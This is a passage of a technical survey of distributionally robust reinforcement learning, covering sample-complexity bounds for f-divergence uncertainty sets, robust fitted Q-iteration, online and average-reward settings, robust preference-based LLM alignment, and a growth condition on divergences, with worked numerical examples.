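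Shi and colleagues cite Duchi and Namkoong as background and take their chi-square dual form from Iyengar. This form caps V at some level α, subtracts √(ρ × variance) from the mean of the capped values, and maximises over α. It is the variance formula from the shrinking balls, and in the example it gives 9 − √(0.2 × 9), or 7.66, without any capping. Shi and colleagues credit Panaganti and Kalathil with a lemma on how close the sample standard deviation is to the true one. These bounds don't use the coverage theorem of Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, because the radius here is fixed.

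Duchi and Namkoong's theorem for a single model could give a bound on the value error that does not depend on the smallest transition probability. V* is a fixed function with values between 0 and H, so their bound applies to each update at V*, with H in place of M. Combined with the argument of Li and colleagues, it gives a value error of order H²/√n for k = 2 and H²/n^(1/3) for k = 1.5, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the radius.

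Li and colleagues instead get 1/√n for every k above 1. Let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Once n exceeds 12/p_min times a logarithm, their value error is at most

3 · 2^k* · k* · H² · √(log(4S²A/δ)/(n·p_min))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition on n rules out the events of probability about 1/n that cause the slower rate. The constant 3 · 2^k* · k* is 24 at k = 2, 72 at k = 1.5 and about 68,000 at k = 1.1. For KL, the limit k = 1, the same paper has a constant of 9, so the growth near k = 1 must come from the proof.

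### Bounds for three divergences

The table gives the total number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of optimal, omitting logarithms, constants and the common factor 1/ε². Chi-square radii are defined with f(t) = (t − 1)².

| Ball of radius ρ | Panaganti and Kalathil | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | S²AH⁴ | S²AH⁴ · (1 + ρ)²/ρ² | SAH² · min(H, 1/ρ) |
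| Chi-square | S²AH⁴ · (1 + ρ) | S²AH⁴ · (1 + ρ)²/(√(1 + ρ) − 1)² | SAH⁴ · (1 + ρ) |
| KL | S²AH⁴ · e^H/ρ² | S²AH⁴/(ρ²p_min²) | – |

Learning without robustness takes SAH³/ε² samples, and no method can do better. The 2021 bound for total variation is larger by a factor of SH, which is 10,000 with 100 states and γ = 0.99. Panaganti and Kalathil attribute this factor to their covering argument and leave open whether it is unavoidable. The bound also has large constants. For 20 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and values of at most 10, their theorem requires about 215 million samples for each of the 200 state-action pairs to get within 1 of the best value with 95% confidence.

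Yang and colleagues' bounds go to infinity as the radius ρ falls to 0, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the unbounded growth in the range of the dual variables, which also caused the factor c/(c − 1) in Duchi and Namkoong's theorem. For very small radii, they suggest using the non-robust bound and adding the small difference between robust and ordinary values. Their KL bound removed the factor e^H, which is about 10^43 at H = 100.

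They also proved a central limit theorem. If the best action in every state is unique, the error of the estimated optimal value, multiplied by √n, converges to a normal distribution whose variance can be estimated from the sample. In simulations, confidence intervals based on this result had coverage close to the nominal 95%.

### Why robustness can cost less or more

Shi and colleagues proved a lower bound for total variation balls that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Robust learning with this ball never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and when ρ is above 1/H, it needs fewer by a factor of about ρH. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, that factor is 20.

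The adversary brings the states' values closer together because it can always move probability ρ to the worst state, wherever the process is. One step therefore preserves at most a share γ(1 − ρ) of the gap in value between the best and worst states. Rewards add at most 1, so the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). In the example, this bound is 4.8, compared with 100 without robustness. Shi and colleagues show that the required n is roughly proportional to the gap.

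The robust policy needs fewer samples when both problems use the same absolute error ε. If ε is instead set to 1% of the largest possible gap in each problem, it is about 1 without robustness and 0.05 with it, and by the same formulas the robust policy then needs about 20 times more samples.

A chi-square ball can't move probability to states that the nominal model never reaches, and it increases rare probabilities the most. For ρ = 1, the upper and lower bounds of Shi and colleagues are both of order SAH⁴/ε², so robust learning needs about H times as many samples as ordinary learning. Yang and colleagues had concluded from their own bounds that robust learning could need fewer samples, including with chi-square balls.

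The process behind their lower bound shows how both conclusions can arise. It is the failing machine from above, with failure probability p and worst-case failure probability q. Its robust value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). An error in the estimate of p changes this value by γq′(p)/(1 − γ(1 − q))² times as much, where q′ is the slope of q as a function of p. The estimate of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so a standard error of ε in the value requires

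n = γ² q′(p)² p(1 − p) / (ε² (1 − γ(1 − q))⁴).

Yang and colleagues' general lower bound has the same form. For γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a chi-square radius of 1, the formula gives:

| Failure probability p | n without robustness | n with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.0001 | 9,400 | 1.6 million |
| 0.000001 | about 100 | 17 million |

At p = 0.01, the adversary makes the machine fail so soon that little future value remains to be estimated. At p = 0.0001, the machine still lasts a long time in the worst case, but q is very sensitive to p, with a slope of about 51, as in the classification example with rare errors. Yang and colleagues set p close to 1 − γ, where robustness appears to require few extra samples. Without robustness, the hardest p is about 0.003, which requires a little over 100,000 samples, so the robust problem is much harder when each problem is measured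 at its hardest p.

### Sharper bounds for KL

The best KL bound before November 2026 was of order SAH⁴/(p_min ε²). Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, lowered it for radii below 1 to

(SAH³/ε²) · (1 + min{e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min, 1/p_min} + H√ρ).

When ρ is below both 1/H² and p_min, this is the ordinary rate, so the bound no longer goes to infinity for small balls. For ρ between 1/H and log(1/p_min), they also proved a lower bound of

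(SAH³/ε²) · max{1, Hρe^ρ, ρ²/(H·p_min)}.

For γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier upper bound is 10,000 times the ordinary rate, the new upper bound is about 142 times, and the lower bound is about 82 times. For other parameter values, the gap between the new upper bound and the lower bound can be larger, up to a factor of max{H, 1/(H·p_min)}.

When the radius ρ exceeds log(1/p_min), the KL ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on one reachable next state s′. The KL divergence of such a distribution is log(1/P(s′)), where P(s′) is the nominal probability of s′. The adversary can then send the process to the worst reachable state with certainty. For p_min = 0.01, this happens above ρ ≈ 4.6. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities. This takes SA/p_min samples up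 to logarithmic factors, however small ε is, and Wang and colleagues show that this number is optimal.

### Adversaries tied across actions

An adversary that chooses separately for every action can be unrealistically strong. Li and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. With independent balls, the adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one.

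In the alternative, S-rectangular model, the adversary has one budget per state, so the divergences for all A actions may add up to at most Aρ. The adversary commits to its transition probabilities before the policy draws an action, so randomising can help the policy. Suppose there are two actions, each nominally leading to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and take f(t) = ½(t − 1)² and ρ = 0.1. If the policy always picks the same action, the adversary uses the whole budget of 0.2 on that action and lowers the expected value to 7.10. The expected value is 7.66 if the policy picks each action with equal probability, because the adversary's best choice is then to split the budget equally.

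The shared budget only partly solves the shop's problem. The adversary can still choose different demand distributions for different orders, but the budget limits the total distortion across them.

Randomised policies make the proof harder because there are infinitely many of them. Yang and colleagues covered them with a grid of about (1 + 4/ε)^(SA) policies. Their bounds grow like S²A² for total variation and KL, and like S²A³ for chi-square. Li and colleagues reduced the bound to SAH⁴/(p_min ε²) for KL and for every fixed k above 1, at any radius. Their theorem covers the estimate of the optimal value, but not the quality of the learned policy. The earlier lower bounds are also proportional to SA, but the upper and lower bounds still depend differently on the horizon. In an inventory simulation with 16 states and 6 actions, the error fell like 1/√n for both KL and chi-square.

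### Average reward

A discount factor gives distant rewards almost no weight, so for systems that should run well indefinitely, such as warehouses or power grids, the long-run average reward per step is a more natural objective. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for the robust version of this objective.

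The main difficulty with average-reward problems is that the adversary can trap the process in one state. If the process leaves a state with probability 0.1 per step, a chi-square ball of radius 0.056, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², already contains a distribution under which it never leaves. The long-run average may then depend on where the process starts, and the usual Bellman equation fails. Chen and colleagues therefore require a small radius and assume that, under every policy, the effect of the starting state on the nominal process fades. The mixing time t_mix measures how many steps this takes.

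One of their two algorithms solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1. Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ gives roughly the average reward, so an error of ε in the average reward corresponds to an error of εH in the discounted value, where H = 1/(1 − γ). For the discounted problem, they prove a sample bound of SA·t_mix²H² divided by the squared error. Substituting εH for the error cancels H and gives SA·t_mix²/ε² for KL and Cressie–Read balls. The other algorithm adds a small probability of jumping to a fixed anchor state at every step, and it produces the same output if that probability is chosen suitably. Neither algorithm requires the mixing time as an input.

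Ordinary average-reward learning needs SA·t_mix/ε² samples. Chen and colleagues compare their bound with this rate, which shows that the bound's dependence on S, A and ε is optimal. The comparison doesn't show whether robust learning needs the bound's extra factor of t_mix.

### Learning without a simulator

A generative model lets the learner sample any state at will. The same theory applies to logged data if every state–action pair makes up at least a fraction μ of it. Shi and colleagues show that 1/μ then replaces SA in their bounds.

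Online learning is harder because the learner sees only the states that its own actions lead to. In *ORVIT*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) study K episodes of H steps each in the nominal environment, where H is now the actual episode length. They measure regret, the total shortfall in robust value over all episodes. Their algorithm explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. For chi-square balls, they state a regret of order √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) and a lower bound of the same order. This regret corresponds to H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² samples. In two small test problems, the algorithm had lower robust regret than a non-robust method and an earlier robust one.

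The KL results are much weaker. The upper bound on regret contains √(exp(2H²)), which is about 10^43 for episodes of ten steps. The lower bound has a factor of 1/(1 − p_min) under the root in the theorem, but the paper's summary table gives this factor as 1/p_min. Both versions of the lower bound grow without limit as ρ goes to 0, which can't be right for a fixed number of episodes, because regret never exceeds KH.

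The chi-square lower bound has a similar problem at ρ = 0, where it would be √(H⁴SAK) even though ordinary online algorithms already achieve √(H³SAK). The upper and lower bounds can therefore match only at larger radii.

Ghosh and colleagues state their upper bound without any assumption about which states the learner sees, but the bound can't hold for every robust MDP. One counterexample is a corridor of 20 states. From each one, whatever the action, the process moves to the next state with probability ¼ and otherwise goes to a safe state that earns 1 per step. At the end of the corridor, one of two actions earns ½ per step from then on and the other earns nothing, and the learner can find out which only by trying them.

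With a chi-square radius of 3 on the (t − 1)² scale, the adversary can raise an event's probability from ¼ to 1. In the worst case the process therefore always reaches the end of the corridor, and the robust value depends only on the action taken there. In training, the learner reaches the end about once in 4^20 episodes, or roughly a trillion. For episodes of 40 steps and ε = 1, the stated sample size is about 500 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each additional corridor state multiplies the number of episodes actually needed by 4, while the stated sample size grows only polynomially.

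Earlier work on online learning made assumptions that exclude such corridors. Lu and co-authors (2024), who used total variation, assumed that the lowest robust value is zero. He and co-authors (2025) assumed a limit on the ratio of how often the worst-case environment visits a state to how often the nominal one does. Their lower bound on regret grows with the square root of this ratio, and the ratio is 4^20 at the end of the corridor.

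## Robust reinforcement learning with learned functions, and language-model alignment, 2022 to 2026

The algorithms for finitely many states search for the dual variable separately at every state–action pair. That is impossible for a robot whose state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and a log of its movements hardly ever contains the same state twice. A remedy first published in 2022 learns a function that takes a state and an action and returns the dual variable. Fitting this function is an ERM problem on logged data, so bounds from supervised learning apply. But those bounds limit the average error over the log, and a policy may lead the system to states that the log rarely contains.

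### Why separate searches fail

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust ϕ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, replace the ball with a penalty. The adversary may choose any distribution P′ over the next states that are possible under the nominal distribution P, but it pays λ times the divergence of P′ from P. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) for the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. The robust update is then

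r(s, a) + γ · min over P′ of { E_P′[V(s′)] + λ D_f(P′‖P) }.

A large λ makes changes expensive, so it acts like a small radius. Since λ is fixed, the dual form has only one free number:

r(s, a) + γ · max over η of { η − λ E_P[f*((η − V(s′))/λ)] }.

For chi-square with f(t) = (t − 1)², the best η is the mean of V(s′) if no next state's value exceeds that mean by more than 2λ. The adversary then lowers the expected value by the variance of V(s′) divided by 4λ. For example, if the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, λ = 10 gives η = 9 and an expected value of 9 − 9/40 = 8.775.

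Panaganti and colleagues describe the penalised problem as an equivalent form of the robust MDP, but leave the exact relation between λ and the radius open. For chi-square, the divergence of the adversary's chosen distribution is the variance of the next value divided by 4λ². A single λ therefore corresponds to a larger radius where the next value is more uncertain, so it can't reproduce a ball with the same radius everywhere.

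If the log contains only one next state for each state-action pair, a separate search at each pair picks η = V(s′) and returns V(s′), because the adversary has nothing to reweight. These values average 9 over the whole log, as if there were no adversary.

### Learning the dual variable

The remedy replaces η with a function g(s, a) and minimises the average over the log of the dual loss

λ f*((g(s, a) − V(s′))/λ) − g(s, a).

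With unlimited data and no restriction on g, this gives the same result as a separate search at every pair with the true P. Each pair's term depends on g only at that pair, so the best g takes the best value at every pair. When there are infinitely many states, a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets justifies exchanging the minimum and the average. Panaganti, Xu, Kalathil and Ghavamzadeh first used this idea in 2022, in robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) for total variation balls. The 2024 paper extends it to penalties based on KL, chi-square and CVaR.

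In the chi-square example, the dual loss simplifies to (g − V(s′))²/(4λ) − V(s′). Minimising it over g is ordinary least-squares regression of the next state's value on the current state and action. The regression pools information across similar states, which makes up for having only one next state for each. If g is flexible enough to fit every logged value exactly, the protection disappears again.

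### Two regressions per round

The algorithm, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration, starts from Q = 0 and repeats two steps for K rounds:

1. Fit g to the log by minimising the average dual loss, with the current Q supplying V(s′).
2. Compute a target for each logged transition, r − γλ f*((g(s, a) − V(s′))/λ) + γ g(s, a), and fit the new Q to these targets by least squares.

The final policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

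In the example, g is 9 after the first step. Without the reward and the discount, the target in the second step is V(s′) − (V(s′) − 9)²/40, which is 9.975 for the good next state and −2.025 for the bad one. The target's expected value is 8.775, the correct robust value, so least squares recovers it without estimating any transition probabilities.

Any other g makes the update too low. For chi-square, the shortfall is γ(g − mean)²/(4λ), so an error of 1 in g lowers the update by less than 0.025 at λ = 10. For every divergence, the average shortfall is γ times the excess dual loss of g, so a standard ERM bound on the dual loss also bounds the error in the robust update.

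### Error bounds for the two regressions

Panaganti and colleagues let Q range over a finite class F and g over a finite class G. Three constants describe the dual loss: c₁ bounds its absolute value, c₂ is its Lipschitz constant in η, and c₃ bounds |η|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error from the first regression is at most

2γc₂c₃ √(2 log|G|/N) + 5c₁ √(2 log(8|F|/δ)/N) + γε_G,

where N is the number of logged transitions and ε_G is the excess dual loss of the best function in G. Boundedness limits how far the average dual loss can stray from its expectation. The Lipschitz condition ensures that the losses are at most c₂ times as complex as the functions in G. The bound has to hold for every function in F at once because Q depends on the same log.

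For the second regression, the root-mean-square error is at most

√(6ε_F) + √(2H² + 18(1 + γc₁)²) · √(18 log(2|F||G|/δ)/N),

where H = 1/(1 − γ) and ε_F measures how well F can represent the updates. This step needs boundedness but not the Lipschitz condition. Because the targets are bounded, the variance of the excess squared loss is at most a constant times its mean, and Bernstein's inequality then gives a squared error of order 1/N. (The paper omits the square on 1 + γc₁, but its derivation requires it. The rate is the same either way.)

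As with finitely many states, no moment condition is necessary, but the constants can be large:

| Penalty | c₁ | c₁ for H = 10, λ = 10 | c₁ for H = 10, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | λ + (2H + 4λ)(H/(2λ) + 2) | 160 | 169 |
| KL | λ(e^(H/λ) − 1) | 17 | 22,025 |

The chi-square constants are larger than necessary because the paper lets η range from −λ to 2H + 2λ, although the best η always lies between the lowest and highest next-state values. Restricting η to [0, H] lowers c₁ from 160 to 10 in the table's first case.

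Both errors fall at the rate 1/√N. Fixing λ avoids the slower rates that Duchi and Namkoong proved for balls with k below 2, because the dual form then contains an ordinary average instead of the k*-th root that appears when λ is minimised along with η.

### How the errors combine

Both bounds concern average errors over the log. To turn them into a guarantee for the policy, Panaganti and colleagues assume that the share of time the process spends at any state–action pair is at most √C times that pair's share of the log, where C is a coverage constant. This must hold for every policy and every transition model within divergence H/λ of the nominal one at each pair. Larger divergences can be ignored because their penalty would exceed H, the most the adversary can gain.

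Suppose the value function from one round has some average error. The next round shrinks it by the factor γ, evaluates it under a different distribution of states, and adds the two regression errors. The new distribution again comes from an allowed model, so the same constant √C applies. Summing over rounds gives a factor H, and going from values to a policy gives another 2H. The policy's robust value is therefore below the best one by at most

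2γ^K H² + 2√C · H² · (first error + second error).

For H = 10 and √C = 10, regression errors totaling 0.001 can reduce the value by 2 units, out of a maximum of 10. The bound is far from practical. With λ = 10, the chi-square divergence, a million functions in each class and 95% confidence, it needs about 18 trillion transitions to fall to 1, even with √C = 1 and two perfect classes.

The coverage constant can be much larger than 1. For example, a machine might slip with probability 0.1 per step and fall after five slips in a row. At λ = H, the chi-square condition allows models in which it slips with probability 0.4. A fall is then 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely as in a log of normal operation. If √C is 1,024, the bound requires about a million times as much data as when C = 1.

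The condition is stronger than the proof requires. At λ = H, the variance of V(s′) is at most H²/4, so the adversary's actual divergence is at most 1/16. The probability of slipping then rises only to 0.175, and a fall becomes about 16 times as likely.

The paper also understates the effect of coverage when it compares its bound with those for finitely many states. If the log is uniform over all SA state-action pairs, the ratio of shares can be as large as SA, so the paper's definition gives √C = SA, but the comparison uses C = SA. With the correct value, C = (SA)², the number of samples grows like (SA)³ rather than (SA)².

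### What comes from the supervised theory

The appendix draws on several standard results:

- The dual form for a penalty, and the conjugate for CVaR, come from Levy and colleagues.
- The exchange of minimum and average is Theorem 14.60 in Rockafellar and Wets's book *Variational Analysis*.
- The bound for the first regression adapts a textbook ERM bound of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, by way of the RFQI paper.
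- The bound for the second regression uses Bernstein's inequality from Vershynin's textbook and a least-squares argument from a reinforcement learning text by Agarwal and co-authors.

Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample theorem is not among them. Panaganti and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the dual form of a ball, but found it hard to use that form in a single proof covering all divergences. The penalty makes such a proof easier because η is then the only dual variable and its range is bounded.

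### Adding online data

The hybrid version combines logged data with new data from the nominal environment. In each of K rounds, it runs the current policy, adds the new transitions to the log, and refits both functions from the last step of an episode to the first. It uses a total variation penalty and assumes a fail state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave. H is now the length of an episode.

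This penalty makes the dual function unnecessary. If the adversary can always reach the fail state, moving a unit of probability there from a state with value V lowers the expected value by V but adds a penalty of λ, so the adversary benefits only when V exceeds λ. The update is therefore the reward plus the expectation of min(V(s′), λ) under the nominal model. The best g is the constant λ, so the algorithm could cap next-state values at λ and skip the first regression.

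A λ of H or more therefore gives no robustness. Panaganti and colleagues relate the penalty to a total variation ball of radius ρ by λ = 1/ρ, but the two can give different values. If the next state is worth either 10 or 0 and its expected value is 9, a ball of radius 0.1 lowers that value to 8, while a penalty with λ = 10 leaves it at 9.

Since the worst case is an expectation under the nominal model, the log no longer has to cover perturbed models. It only has to represent the states that the best robust policy visits in the nominal environment, because the online data cover those that the learned policies visit. A transfer coefficient C(π*) measures this. It compares the average update error under the best policy's visits with the average error over the log, and never exceeds the largest ratio between the two distributions. The total shortfall over K rounds is of order

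max(C(π*), 1) · √(dK) · H(λ + H) · log(|F||G|/δ),

so the average policy's shortfall falls like 1/√K. Here d is the dimension of a bilinear structure, which requires the average update errors under each policy to be inner products of d-dimensional vectors.

That rate is useful only if F and G represent the required functions almost exactly. In the appendix, the approximation error has a factor of K^(5/2) that the main theorem omits. Dividing by K leaves an average error that grows like K^(3/2).

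The proof also relies on a new ERM lemma with an error bound of order 1/N for any bounded loss. This bound can't hold in general, since ERM has an excess risk of 1/√n in about a third of samples in Duchi and Namkoong's median problem. The lemma does hold for the total variation penalty, because the constant g = λ has the lowest dual loss at every data point.

### Pessimism about the data and the environment

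An offline learner can also avoid actions that the data cover poorly. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) build a confidence region of transition models that fit the logged data. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, where the worst case is taken over all models in the region and the ball around each of them.

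Suppose a log contains 10,000 tries of action A, of which 10% failed, and ten tries of action B, all successful. Success is worth 10 and failure 0. A plug-in chi-square ball gives B a robust value of 10, because reweighting the observed successes can't add failures. But ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Reweighting within a ball of radius 0.1, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², can raise that 26% to about 45%. B's doubly pessimistic value is therefore about 5.5, compared with about 7.6 for A, so the learner picks A.

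If the region contains the true model, the shortfall depends only on how well the data determine the best policy's value, by the same argument as in Zeng and Lam's bound. The logged data need to cover only that policy, but under every model in the ball.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the error is of order 1/√n for n logged episodes when the transition model is finite, factored, a kernel model or a neural network. They also extend the method to games with several players. The method is computationally demanding because it must maximize over policies a minimum taken over two nested sets of models. Panaganti and colleagues say that, apart from methods based on Q-iteration or actor–critic training, few robust methods with guarantees for large state spaces are tractable.

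### Linear models

In a linear model, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same d unknown distributions, with known weights that depend on the state and action. In 2022, Ma and co-authors proposed letting the adversary perturb each of the d components separately, an assumption known as d-rectangularity. The worst case at any state-action pair is then a mixture of d worst cases. With 20 components, an update requires 20 searches for dual variables, regardless of the number of states. The decomposition also works if an f-divergence penalty on each component replaces the ball.

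Blanchet and colleagues' method also works for this linear model under partial coverage. The linear assumption restricts the adversary as well as the nominal model, because all state–action pairs with the same weights must have the same worst case.

### Actor–critic methods with KL balls

Actor–critic methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a value function, the critic. This makes them better suited to continuous actions such as motor torques, where finding the action with the highest Q is itself a hard problem. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DR-SAC*, give a robust version of soft actor–critic (SAC), a widely used method that adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. Their adversary picks from a KL ball of radius δ, and the worst-case expected value is

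max over β of { −β log E_P[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βδ }.

A learned function again supplies β, but the update now needs several next states per pair because the logarithm is outside the expectation. For the next state worth 10 or 0 and β = 5, the first term is about 7.5, but computing it from one next state at a time and averaging the results gives 9. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random samples, to produce several next states for each pair. The network's errors then carry over into the robust update, and a rare failure that the network never generates can't affect the policy. The dual form with two free numbers has no logarithm outside the expectation, so learning a second function would also avoid the problem.

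On five continuous control tasks, the method's average reward under perturbations was up to 9.8 times that of ordinary SAC, though a ratio of rewards can be large simply because the baseline nearly fails. The method took over 80% less time to train than RFQI. The convergence theorem assumes exact updates and finitely many actions, so it doesn't cover the continuous version used in the experiments.

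### Conditions that a log can't confirm

Apart from the linear models, the methods place different demands on the log:

| Method | Adversary | What the log must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues, offline | f-divergence penalty | Every policy, under every nearby model |
| Panaganti and colleagues, hybrid | Total variation penalty | The best robust policy in the nominal environment |
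| Blanchet and colleagues | Ball around each model | The best robust policy, under every model in the ball |

None of these conditions can be verified from the log alone, because the first involves models that nobody has sampled from and the other two involve a policy that is unknown until the problem is solved. An engineer with a simulator can perturb it and compare the visited states with those in the log, but this covers only the perturbations and policies the engineer tries.

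Completeness is just as hard to check. It requires that for every Q in F and g in G, the updated function is also close to some member of F. A larger F doesn't necessarily help, because the updates of the added functions must be close to members of F too. Held-out error is a poor guide because the targets are random, which makes noise hard to distinguish from a poor fit. The theorems also assume that each regression finds the global minimum, which neural network training doesn't guarantee.

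### Preference-based training of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers. Typically, a reward model learns from these comparisons how to score answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The people who make the comparisons may differ from later users in location, demographics or what they ask about. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, use distributionally robust learning to guard against the resulting preference shift.

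They build on REBEL, a 2024 method that turns each policy update into a regression. For a prompt x, the current model generates two answers, a¹ and a². Let u(a) be the logarithm of the factor by which the new model changes the probability of answer a. With step size τ, the loss is

( [u(a¹) − u(a²)]/τ − [r(x, a¹) − r(x, a²)] )².

If a¹ scores 2 points higher than a² and τ = 0.5, the loss is zero when the update multiplies the odds of a¹ against a² by e, about 2.7.

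The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the largest expected loss over a ball around the distribution of the training examples. One ball surrounds the whole dataset, so the method doesn't need a dual function. With a chi-square ball, each update searches for a single number. With a KL ball, each example gets a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. If the KL dual variable λ is 1, an example with loss 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with loss 0. Mislabelled comparisons also tend to have high losses, so the outlier problem from classification also occurs here. The third version uses a Wasserstein ball and penalises large gradients.

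Sahu and Wells assume that rewards are linear in d features, that policies have log-probabilities that are linear up to normalisation, and that the data vary in every feature direction. They first prove a bound of order √(d/n) on the squared parameter error, then improve it to d/n, the rate of non-robust training. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, this lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. They apply the same argument to robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Earlier proofs for these robust versions had given √(d/n).

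Part of the improvement over robust DPO is in the constants. DPO's logistic loss has little curvature when rewards are far apart, which makes the parameters hard to estimate. Its curvature is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 but only 0.0066 at a difference of 5, whereas squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

Under the linear assumptions, ordinary and robust training can also have the same solution. If the reward and the policy use the same features, and the allowed parameters include the exact solution, one parameter vector has zero loss on every example and therefore minimises the expected loss under every reweighting. The choice of ball matters only when the reward is not linear in the policy's features, the scores are noisy or the parameter set is too small. A developer can test the fit on existing examples, but not on the answers of future users.

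The source of the scores also affects which shifts the ball protects against. If one fixed reward model supplies them, reweighting prompts and answers can't change which of two answers scores higher. To cover a group with different preferences, the data must contain scores that reflect those preferences. Sahu and Wells illustrate the problem with a user population that doesn't overlap with the training population at all. The KL and chi-square balls contain no such population, so only the Wasserstein version could protect against that shift.

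Sahu and Wells tested the DRO-REBEL methods on three tasks: a controlled task about the emotion a text expresses, a larger one that combines several reward objectives, and a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The first two repeat the benchmarks of an earlier paper on robust DPO, and the third tests transfer to a domain outside the training data. They report that DRO-REBEL did better than earlier robust and non-robust methods on preference mixtures absent from training, across several model and dataset sizes.

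## Which divergences allow guarantees for every distribution: the growth condition of 2026

Most proofs about f-divergence balls cover one divergence or one family at a time, and their results differ widely. In April 2026, Li traced much of the difference to how fast f(t)/t grows as t increases. For a bounded loss, a fixed radius and one model chosen in advance, the theorems address whether a single sample size is large enough for every distribution P.

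### The price of making a rare event likely

Suppose an event has probability p and the adversary raises it to q. The weight on the event is q/p, so this uses up

p · f(q/p) = q · g(q/p), where g(t) = f(t)/t,

of the radius. Lowering the probability of everything else uses up some more. (Here f has its minimum at 1. Adding a multiple of t − 1 always achieves this without changing the divergence.)

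If g(t) has a finite limit g∞ as t grows, the event adds at most q · g∞ to the divergence, however small p is. A ball of fixed radius can then allow the same q even when p is one in a trillion. If g grows without limit, the amount added for any given q goes to infinity as p goes to 0, so very rare events hardly matter.

If an event has probability p = 0, every distribution in the usual ball also gives it probability 0. When g∞ is finite, the robust risk therefore jumps as p rises from 0. For losses of 0 or 1 and a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case error rate is p + 0.1 for every small positive p, but 0 for p = 0. The last column below gives the size q of this jump for ρ = 0.1, where q solves q · g∞ + f(1 − q) = ρ.

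| Divergence | f(t) | f(t)/t for large t | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | tends to ½ | 0.100 |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | tends to 1 | 0.098 |
| Burg entropy | −log t + t − 1 | tends to 1 | 0.095 |
| Neyman chi-square | (t − 1)²/t | tends to 1 | 0.091 |
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | grows like log t | 0 |
| Jeffreys (KL in both directions) | (t − 1) log t | grows like log t | 0 |
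| Cressie–Read, k > 1 | see the formula for f_k | grows like t^(k−1) | 0 |
| CVaR | 0 up to 1/α, then infinite | infinite beyond 1/α | 0 |

### When f(t)/t stays bounded

The jump makes a uniform guarantee impossible, which can be shown with the same two-point method as Duchi and Namkoong's lower bound. Suppose a classifier never errs under P₁ and errs with probability 10⁻⁸ under P₂. About 99% of samples of a million cases from P₂ contain no error. With total variation and ρ = 0.1, the robust risk is 0 under P₁ and 0.1 under P₂, so any estimate from an error-free sample is off by at least 0.05 under one of them. The same problem occurs with larger samples if the error probability under P₂ is small enough.

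Li proved this for every f with a finite limit g∞, provided f is finite near t = 1. For any estimator and any n, there is a distribution on which the estimator's error is at least a constant with probability at least ¼, and the constant depends only on f and the radius. The result also rules out guarantees that hold for every distribution under the Cressie–Read divergences with k below 1, which Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample theorem had not covered.

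Guarantees are easier to obtain for a single fixed distribution P. Li gives a sample size that depends on P through L, the largest weight that a nearly worst-case reweighting needs. For total variation with ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, L is about 100, and the bound on n is of order L²/ε². The printed theorem takes the larger of two candidates for L, one of which is infinite for these divergences once ε is small. The proof uses only the other candidate, so the maximum should presumably be a minimum.

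### Sample sizes when f(t)/t grows without limit

Li calls g the growth function and writes g⁻¹(y) for the smallest t ≥ 1 at which g reaches y. For losses between 0 and M, any estimator with error ε needs a sample of at least order

M²/ε² + (M/ε) · g⁻¹(ρM/(2ε)).

The first term is the usual error in estimating a mean, and the second arises because the sample can miss a rare event. Let w = g⁻¹(ρM/(2ε)), and let a loss of M have probability p = ε/(Mw). Raising that probability to ε/M adds (ε/M) · g(w) to the divergence, which is at most half the radius. For small ε, the other half allows for the lower probability of the other outcomes. The robust risk is then at least ε, yet a sample of fewer than 1/(2p) points contains no loss of M at least half the time.

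The plug-in estimator reaches error ε with a sample of order

(M/ε²) · max over ε′ from ε to M of { ε′ · g⁻¹(4ρM/ε′) } + (M/ε) · g⁻¹(4ρM/ε),

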